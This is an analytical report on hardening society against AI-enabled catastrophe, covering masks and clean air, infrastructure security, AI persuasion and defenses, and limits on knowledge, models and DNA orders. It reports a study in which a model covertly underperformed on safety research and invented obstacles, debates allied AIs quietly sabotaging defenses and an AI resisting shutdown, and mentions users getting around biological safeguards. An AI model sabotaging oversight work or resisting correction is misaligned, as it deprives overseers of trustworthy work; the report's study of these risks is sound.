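Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out a plan of this kind in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Its four parts are masks, clean indoor air, early detection and medical treatments. Masks and clean air come first because they use physical barriers and chemistry that a microbe cannot easily evolve or be engineered to defeat. He had in mind the worst cases, in which fatality rates would be near 100%, people would be too frightened to leave home, and the economy could collapse within weeks.

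The masks are elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubbery facepiece and replaceable filters. By Snyder-Beattie's figures, they cost about $10 each, last 20 years in storage, and work for six months without a new filter. At that price, a country could equip 50 million essential workers for $500 million, or a population of 330 million for $3.3 billion, plus the cost of storing and distributing the masks. This is cheap compared with almost any other defense against catastrophe. The technology is ready, but a mask helps only if its owner already has it when the outbreak starts, and people have to take it off to eat.

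Clean air has to protect people during those hours. Snyder-Beattie's cheapest option is to kill airborne microbes with vapor from propylene glycol, a common chemical found in stage smoke. He says industry already makes enough of it to treat the indoor spaces people would need. That makes the vapor a plausible emergency measure, but people would be breathing it for months rather than for the length of a concert, so governments would want good safety data before recommending it to whole populations.

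Germicidal ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 222 nanometers could run all the time, because it damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into the chamber, and the lamps reduced the amount in the air by about 98%. That is a strong result for one room, but it does not show how much less disease there would be in a city where people also meet in homes, buses and corridors without the lamps.

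### Buterin's estimate, and the gaps in it

The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number commonly estimated at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, used the reproduction number to estimate what hardening could do. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. He supposed that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that it could fall by another factor of 3 if infected people found out immediately and stayed away from others, and that a simple boost to the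 immune defenses of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which would lower a reproduction number of 15 to about 0.8 and cause the disease to die out.

The factors are illustrative, and Buterin gives the total only as "perhaps 10-20x", or more. At the low end of that range, a disease with a reproduction number of 15 would still spread, because the number would fall only to 1.5. The estimate also assumes that the measures apply everywhere. If they affect only a share *c* of transmission, the reproduction number becomes its original value times (1 − *c* + *c*/18).

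| Share of transmission covered | Disease starting at 15 | Disease starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

At 80% coverage, the less contagious disease dies out but the more contagious one keeps spreading. Stopping the first takes about 71% coverage, which a determined country might reach, while stopping the second takes about 99%, which would have to include most kitchens and bedrooms. After a point, better equipment hardly helps. Even if the measures blocked all transmission wherever they applied, at 80% coverage each case of the more contagious disease would still infect three other people on average.

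Coverage here means a share of transmission, which can differ greatly from the share of buildings with filters. Putting lamps in every office would achieve little if most people caught the disease at home. The calculation also averages over places that may differ widely. If the unprotected fifth of transmission all happened in a few poor countries, the disease would spread there at its full rate of 15 and might kill a large part of their populations, even if it died out elsewhere.

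Multiplying the three factors assumes that they work independently, but they overlap. Clean air at the office adds little if people isolate at home as soon as they are infected. The factor of 3 also depends on people isolating voluntarily, because confinement by a government is a restriction, not hardening. Without that factor, the other two cut transmission only sixfold, which takes a disease from 15 to 2.5 even with full coverage.

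A reproduction number below 1 still allows some deaths. At 0.7, each person infected at the start leads to two or three further infections before the chain ends, so an attack that infected 100,000 people directly could reach more than 300,000. That would be a disaster, but humanity would survive it.

Buterin acknowledges that his measures don't cover every biological threat. One exception is mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Limiting who can build such organisms may be the better answer.

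### How much time the defenses buy

Partial hardening is useful even when it cannot stop an outbreak. Suppose an outbreak begins with one person and each round of infection takes a week. At a reproduction number of 15, new infections would reach a billion in about eight weeks. At 3.7, it would take about 16 weeks. In the simplest epidemic model, the slower disease would still eventually infect about 97% of people if nothing else changed, so the extra eight weeks would help mainly by giving people time to deploy something better.

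A vaccine would probably not arrive in time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorized the first vaccine that had passed a large trial that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to shorten that process to 100 days. Even if scientists identified the slower disease on its first day and met that target, the disease would have infected more than 100 million people by then, and factories would still have to make the doses. This is why Snyder-Beattie's plan uses masks and clean air to keep people alive while they wait for a vaccine.

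Earlier detection shortens the defensive lag, the time between an attack becoming possible and its defense being in place. PCR, the usual laboratory test for a virus, copies a genetic sequence that scientists already know, so it cannot find something entirely new. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, such as sewage, and can pick out an unfamiliar sequence. If the slower disease grows 3.7-fold every week, finding it a week earlier means responding to roughly a quarter as many infections. Buterin thinks widespread sequencing would make it very hard for a disease to spread around the world undetected. This monitoring could fail if too few places took part or if officials hesitated over an ambiguous signal.

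The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, describes what the United States would need to build. It calls for a nationwide monitoring system, paid for over several years by a trust fund, with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how quickly it detects a threat. Major hospitals would keep clinical trials ready to start, with contracts already in place, to speed up the response. Private laboratories and factories would join a reserve modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines lend planes to the military in an emergency. The government would also pay for prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses.

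These proposals address the right delays. AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, but researchers would still need volunteers and time to test it. The recommendations do not include costs, and the need to recommend so much from scratch suggests that the country is far from ready. CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after an April workshop that many experts see America as more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

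The Belfer Center argues more broadly that visible resilience deters attackers, because they lose confidence that an attack will work. It also recommends investing in tracing outbreaks to whoever caused them. Both should help more against governments than against a doomsday cult. The center's recommendations go beyond hardening, though, and start with prevention, including mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which are a capability limit.

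The main obstacle may be deciding to prepare in advance, rather than money or technology. Commenting on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses ahead of time. A rich majority with aligned AI would have better plans and cheaper equipment, but it would still have to decide to buy masks before a plague started.

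### Who would build the defenses

Buterin thinks AI would solve much of the deployment problem. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He says this would require local authorities to run their own physical security without depending on the strongest AI, that AI to be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and people to still want to defend themselves.

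In the same discussion, Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI and the company behind it could foil any particular method of attack, including biological weapons, if they prepared carefully. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for a friendly rival to exist. The first highly capable AIs might be misaligned and use their lead to buy up or outcompete other companies, and they would then build the protective devices. The alignment researcher Abram Demski also objected that, because all the best AIs in the scenario are allied, they could quietly fail to produce any defense that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it.

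Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might transform the world, replied that people could catch an AI doing this. A company could separately ask its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defenses. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that the evidence would ever be clear enough to act on. He said that outside experts could easily list reforms that would make OpenAI more accountable, and that OpenAI is not carrying out most of them, but not everyone concludes that it is malicious. An AI could likewise run a showy program of defensive projects that left out the ones that mattered. Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison was too gloomy for a company whose whole staff wanted the defenses. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation, since he had been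 imagining leaders who trusted their AI and a few worried employees.

An experiment by OpenAI has since shown that an AI can hold back in this way. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

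The result supports Kokotajlo and Demski's view on whether sabotage would be visible. It is weaker evidence of a plot, because the drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks a model could reasonably have refused many of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Nobody has shown a similar drop in work on vaccines or air filters. The result also gives Davidson some support, since OpenAI measured the gap by comparing similar tasks, which is close to what he had proposed.

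People who have aligned, competitive AI don't have to depend on a saboteur, but they do have to know which of their systems are aligned. Kokotajlo feared that being six months behind the leading AI would be enough to lose, because a more powerful AI might find a strategy the defenders had not considered. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making AI safe to set a careful company back by more than that.

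Davidson thought six months would be fine, because an AI takeover and the spread of physical infrastructure would both take years. Whether he is right depends on the attacker. To outlive humanity, an AI would first need its own power stations and factories, and building them would give defenders time to install filters and lamps. But a cultist who wants everyone dead doesn't need that infrastructure, and a small group with a laboratory could be ready long before anyone had refitted millions of buildings. Against that kind of attacker, the most useful defenses are those that people can make and store in advance, such as masks.

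### Power, water and food

A plague could also kill people who never caught it. If the staff of power stations and waterworks stayed home, pumps and refrigerators would stop, and so would food deliveries. The 50 million masks for essential workers are partly meant to prevent this.

Someone could also attack the machinery directly, most likely through its computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach its Critical rating for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can also earn the rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The GPT-6.2 models that followed in November have the same rating.

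Defenders can use the same abilities to find the flaws first. Buterin expects them to win in the end, because developers with a superhuman bug-finder would run it on their code before releasing it. This reasoning fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. Buterin also says the most carefully written software already has fewer bugs than it used to, but his evidence is thin because it comes from an AI-generated survey. He expects some bugs to survive, mostly in software that nobody's safety depends on or where people's intentions are hard to specify, but neither should be true of a water pump's controls.

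The repairs will take time, because a power company has to install each one on equipment it cannot easily switch off. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer their most capable cybersecurity configurations only to vetted users. This gives defenders a head start by keeping the tools from other people, so it is already a mild capability limit.

Some hardening works even if the software fails. Engineers can keep manual controls and spare parts, and households can store water and food. A city that loses power can usually get help from its neighbors, so the worst case is a failure across many regions at once, when no neighbor has help to spare. An epidemic would make such a failure worse, because ventilation and germicidal lamps need electricity, although masks don't.

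## Checking how far minds can be protected without new restrictions

Masks protect only people willing to wear them. An attacker who could persuade people that no plague was coming, or that anyone preparing for one was a criminal, would not need to defeat the masks. Buterin's plan therefore depends on people still wanting to defend themselves.

An attacker could also use persuasion instead of a plague. Suppose a woman's AI runs a large company for her, and its goal is "whatever she wants." A rival befriends her, and after six months of conversation she decides to give the company to a foundation that the rival controls. Her AI carries out the transfer skillfully and in good faith. The rival has redirected the AI by changing what its owner wants, without harming her. Christiano suggests that this weakness might be worse than physical fragility, because people are fairly willing to isolate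 themselves physically from something frightening, but would feel they were losing much more if they had to stop talking to one another.

He separates this from the problem that some values may be easier to argue for than others. A simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win converts more easily than the complicated mixture of things most people care about. An equally persuasive adviser might talk the woman in the example out of the gift, but equal skill helps less when one side's position is easier to argue for, so here the strategy-stealing assumption fails even between equally good persuaders. Christiano thinks this second problem is more important, partly because it could arise before AI is powerful. He endorses some kinds of argument and is willing to see them change people's values, but not arguments found by searching through every possible one for whatever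 worked. That search would be even easier against an uploaded mind that the attacker could copy and practice on.

### Mistakes, and what people want on reflection

Wei Dai objected that people make many kinds of mistakes in pursuing their goals, and falling for a manipulator is only one of them. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than an AI that pursues its user's real goals directly, especially if rivals are looking for errors to exploit. Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. The player can see that the machine is getting the better position but still doesn't know what to play. Their only hope is to let a machine of their own choose every move, and then they are no longer making the decisions.

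Christiano replied that Dai was imagining instructions that were too narrow, such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." Christiano meant something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of the company and its profits." The AI would choose how to do this, using everything a rival would know about which resources are worth having, guided by what its user would prefer on reflection.

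This mostly answers the chess example, since the user no longer has to understand the moves. It also gives the AI a reason not to treat its user's latest words as final. The woman's AI might predict that she would be appalled to learn how her new friend had won her over, so it could delay the transfer and tell her.

But someone has to decide what counts as reflection. Another commenter pointed out that people would change their minds about many things on reflection, so an AI that serves their reflective preferences will often displease them now. Christiano accepted that any particular process of reflection could fail to capture what a person really wants. Dai also worried that an AI might resist being switched off because it believed, perhaps wrongly, that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that it may be wise to make AI always accept correction, even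 when people wouldn't want this on reflection.

That precaution seems sensible, but it brings back part of the original weakness, because a manipulated owner could then "correct" the AI into making the transfer. The AI would also need to tell manipulation from an honest change of mind, and if the manipulation began before the owner started using the AI, it would have no earlier version of the owner to compare with the current one. Christiano's reply therefore protects better against a sudden trick than against a slow campaign. How much this matters depends on how easily AI can change people's minds.

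### What AI persuaders have done so far

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest test. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, those in the average condition moved 9.4 points toward the AI's side. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o.

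Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it personal details about the listener added less than half a point, despite widespread fears about messages tailored to individuals. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more. It raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, so someone could build a capable persuader without a leading company's model.

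The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o focused on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The errors may have come from making so many claims.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, describes persuasion experiments that David Rand and colleagues ran during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. It slightly strengthened the views of those who already supported its candidate and had a larger effect on those who did not. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade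 them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

By 2026, AI was better at persuasion than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by about 4 points.

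The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The share of its claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied.

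Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. A shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

To redirect somebody's AI, though, an attacker must get that person to give it an order, and changing their opinion may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. This is somewhat reassuring for the owner of a powerful AI, because the easiest orders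 to extract may be ones the owner was already partly inclined to give.

### How far this is from persuading anyone of anything

An average shift of 13 points might take someone from mild disagreement to mild agreement. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of the people who began opposed to a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The result is striking, but it comes from paid participants discussing ordinary British policy questions. Nobody has shown that an AI can talk a general into surrendering or a founder into giving away a company.

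AI can also persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. These averages are similar, but large shifts more often favored the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points away from the conspiracy and only 7% moving that far toward it. More worryingly, people the AI had misled rated its arguments more highly than people it had told the truth did, and their trust in AI rose more.

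Future models will be more persuasive, but their persuasiveness may have limits. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.6 points, a thousandfold increase would add less than 5. That trend may not hold, and it leaves out improvements in training, which made one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another of the same size. The experiments also mostly measure the effect of a single conversation. People who use the same chatbot every day for years may be much easier to influence, and nobody yet knows whether the effects build up.

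Persuasion that slightly shifts many people's views is probably a more immediate danger than an irresistible argument. Even if a majority of people have aligned AI, they still have to decide together whether to buy masks or shut down a rival, and a lasting shift of two points could change the result of a close vote.

### A second AI on the listener's side

Buterin's main defense is an AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person and checks what reaches them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone for dangerous links and false rumors. He argues that a superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by an analyzer only slightly less capable than itself. This could work even if the analyzer would lose a debate with the persuader, since its owner might only need to know that a claim was false or that somebody was rushing them.

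The closest test is *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with chatbots scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. For some participants, a separate AI watched the conversation and issued warnings through an animated dog. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand had no clear effect, and making them type a response to each warning did not add to the benefit.

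The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people, and people still followed most of the bad recommendations. But the experiment shows why automatic checking is useful, since 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a paragraph explaining that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This cut the AI's effect on political attitudes by about 48% without significantly lowering trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

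Warnings may work less well on other subjects. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that announcing an AI's intention to persuade did not detectably weaken its ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories. This may be because people discount advocacy when they expect it but still respond to evidence. If so, attackers could get around a warning by selecting true facts or inventing false ones.

Corrections after the fact also look promising. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims, and belief in the conspiracy fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers could tell people with authority that the previous chatbot had misled them. A personal AI would lack that authority, so it would have to earn people's trust, and an attacker could try to destroy that trust.

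In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had it correct a mistaken belief about economics. The accusation made the corrections 28% less effective. Most of the benefit survived, which is good news for defensive AI, but the attack required only a short message. People would also need to keep using the defensive AI, since such conversations "Build No Lasting Discernment Skills," according to the full title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

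In his comment on Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky objected that no defensive AI was ready when chatbots began to reinforce people's delusions. His point about timing is strong, because OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after the chatbot began to validate harmful and delusional statements, and *AI Watchdog* was still describing a prototype in August 2026. This failure shows that defensive AI can lag more than a year behind a danger that comes from a product people enjoy using. It doesn't show that defensive AI cannot work, and people with aligned AI would already have a suitable assistant.

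### Protecting decisions as well as people

Buterin accepts that getting defensive AI to everyone quickly would be very hard, so he would start with the people who make the most important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at some companies. Equipping a few thousand of them is much more realistic than equipping a whole population, and many already consult several AIs. However, equipping only this group would not protect the voters who choose the politicians.

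He also wants people to draw on many sources of information, and he welcomes the breakup of the internet into smaller communities. The benefit depends on how independent the sources are. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of persuading each of five trustees, and all five must approve a transfer. The attacker's chance of persuading all five is about 0.03% if they judge independently, but it could be close to 20% if they all rely on the same chatbot.

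Another easy precaution is for an owner to instruct an AI to wait ten months before carrying out any irreversible transfer. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of AI's effect remained after that long. A manipulator could keep talking to the owner throughout, but each conversation would give the owner's friends and defensive AI another chance to notice. The delay would also give Christiano's "on reflection" a practical meaning, since the AI could check whether the owner still wanted the same thing. Waiting would not help with urgent decisions, such as how to respond to a plague.

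Complete isolation would be safer still. In Christiano's version, people would talk to others only in extremely controlled settings, but he doubts they would accept this. Isolation would be lonely, and it would cut people off from the friends and good arguments that help them work out what they want, which their AI still has to learn. Avoiding unknown chatbots is a much smaller sacrifice, but an AI can still influence people indirectly by persuading one person who then persuades others.

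### What rules would add

Telling people that they are talking to an AI is honest, but it does almost nothing to protect them from persuasion. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to do this since August 2, 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 British adults during the week before the rule took effect. A chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of people in every group could already tell that it was an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found the same for written messages.

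Showing people the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, cut the shift to 6.3 points. A law could require political campaigns and companies to do this, but a secret attacker would ignore the law or lie. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested gives similar protection without the persuader's cooperation. A disclosure rule therefore adds little against the attackers who matter most for human fragility.

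The AI Act already bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. But this ban may not cover the most effective way to change opinions in these experiments, which was to offer many facts, because few people would call that manipulation.

Requiring AI to be truthful might do more. When Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Developers can build this in without a law, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But neither a law nor a developer's safeguard would stop someone who trains an open model for propaganda.

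Rules look most useful for products that people already trust. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants flagged only 4% of flattering messages but followed 77% of the recommendations that came with flattery. Users are unlikely to install a defense against flattery they like and don't notice, and a company may profit from that flattery. A ban on deliberately building chatbots to flatter or deceive users could be enforced against companies with known products, and it would leave people free to argue for whatever they believed.

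Wider limits would do more harm. If a law forbade false political claims by AI, somebody would have to decide what was false, and a government could use that power against its critics. A cap on how much an AI may write would remove its advantage over human persuaders, but also much of its ability to explain a complicated subject or correct a mistake. Small charities that cannot afford professional campaigners would lose a cheap advocate. Even disclosure can hurt honest users. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and favored stronger penalties. People might react the same way to a health agency that used a chatbot to urge them to wear masks.

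Narrow rules about deception and hidden purposes are probably worth these drawbacks. General restrictions on AI persuasion are much harder to justify when a short warning can halve the persuasion's effect on political opinions and most of the effect fades within a year. They would be easier to justify if an AI could reliably get people to act against their firm convictions, or if the effects of daily conversations turned out to accumulate.

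## Limiting access to dangerous capabilities

Rules can do little to stop people from using persuasion to cause harm, because anyone can talk. Engineering a disease is harder because it takes knowledge, which an AI might provide, as well as laboratory tools and genetic material. An attacker who lacks any one of these cannot succeed, so governments do not have to restrict them all. The best one to limit is the one that attackers would find hardest to replace and whose restriction would harm other people least.

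### Knowledge

In July 2026, the United States government stopped funding seven kinds of research that could make diseases more dangerous, such as work that might help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, describes how the policy works. Researchers must weigh a project's risks before they apply for money. A new independent board reviews doubtful cases, so funding agencies no longer judge their own projects. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for five years.

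The policy bars only federal funding, and it cannot withdraw what scientists have already published. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, officials will later explore ways to manage privately funded research. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says the policy does not forbid purely computational research, including software that could design new organisms, unless a country or organization of concern takes part.

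Most of the burden falls on scientists who study disease. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, paused 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier order, and they remain on hold. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others study antibodies and do not work directly with a pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. A microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting the research.

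These problems are hard to avoid when attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A study of how a virus escapes antibodies could help design a better vaccine, but a cultist could also use it years after it was published. Limits on knowledge therefore make the most sense before anyone has made the discovery.

### AI models

A developer can keep an AI ignorant of a subject by leaving it out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering out documents about biology that attackers could misuse, then training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The models knew much less about the topics chosen to stand in for biological threats, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million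 tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a far more capable model might work out some of what its developers had removed. Vaccine designers need some of the same information, so a developer might have to train a second, unfiltered model for them and decide who may use it.

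The leading companies already use vetted access to decide who may use their strongest cybersecurity tools. In biology, a company could answer a question from a known vaccine laboratory that it would refuse from a stranger. Vetting allows more useful work than refusing everyone, but it depends on identity checks and on safeguards that users can't easily get around. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards, including measures to keep out users from certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, they were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. The incident suggests that the safeguards are unreliable, and probably also that they obstruct legitimate research.

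Vetting works only while the company keeps the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy, and removing its refusals can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, as it did in Esvelt's test. The developer cannot take the copies back. Withholding weights avoids this, but the best open models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so an open model might gain the same dangerous ability within a year. Keeping weights closed also prevents independent researchers and small companies from studying and adapting the model, and leaves them dependent on a few large firms.

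Biological design tools, AI systems that work with genetic sequences or proteins, often have fewer safeguards. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies the Evo series as one of the few with any. The Belfer Center concludes that governance of leading AI models depends too heavily on voluntary restraint, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal rules requiring developers to secure model weights or report incidents.

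### DNA orders

An attacker can copy a file for free but has to get physical DNA from somewhere. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a review of more than 200 other items that could be restricted, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it shows who is buying and what they want, whereas buying a pipette reveals nothing about the buyer's plans. Only about 200 companies worldwide sell DNA as long as a gene. The guide's authors work at Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds screening projects, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but their reasons are good.

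Screening a DNA order means comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many suppliers have done this voluntarily for years. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy.

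Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services will also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

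The same buyers must get their benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. A certified machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The previous policy, from 2024, covered the sale of the machines but did not require them to check each job.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Under the 2024 policy, suppliers attested to their own compliance. Grantees who break the new rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The requirements will be phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

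The biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s coverage. Endy and other experts also saw weaknesses. NIST has a lot to do quickly and no guarantee of enough money. Esvelt considers some key terms vague, including the length at which screening begins. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that the rules for machines apply only to new ones. The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines.

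### How much screening could stop

Suppliers have done poorly in tests. IFP cites several exercises in which testers obtained sequences that suppliers should have caught, because some companies did not screen and others screened badly. Critics disputed the methods of a 2025 test, but unpublished studies done with industry and government reached the same general conclusion. Another study used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. Developers have since patched the software. In a laboratory test, harmless proteins altered in the same way did not reliably work.

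Screening can still be useful when a few suppliers are careless, because an attacker may not know which ones they are. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities when LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

The comparison with car theft overstates the benefit of screening. A thief steals many cars, so even a small chance of being caught each time adds up, while an attacker may need only one successful purchase. In IFP's own model of an attacker looking for DNA, screening by 10% or 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing. The benefit grows quickly once more than half of suppliers screen, and IFP's goal is 80%.

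A simple version of such a model shows why refusing an order is not enough. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, and those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. After each refusal, there is some chance that police catch the attacker or that the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. With made-up figures for that chance, the attacker's probability of eventually getting the DNA would be:

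| Suppliers that screen | 10% chance that a refusal ends the attempt | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

At 80% coverage, four attackers in five eventually succeed if almost nobody investigates refused orders, but fewer than one in three do if a refusal usually leads to an arrest. The reporting rules in NSTM-6 may therefore prevent more attacks than the refusals themselves. In the middle case, where 44% succeed, screening would cut the 50-year risk in the earlier thousand-actor model from 39% to about 20%, provided that every attack needed a DNA order.

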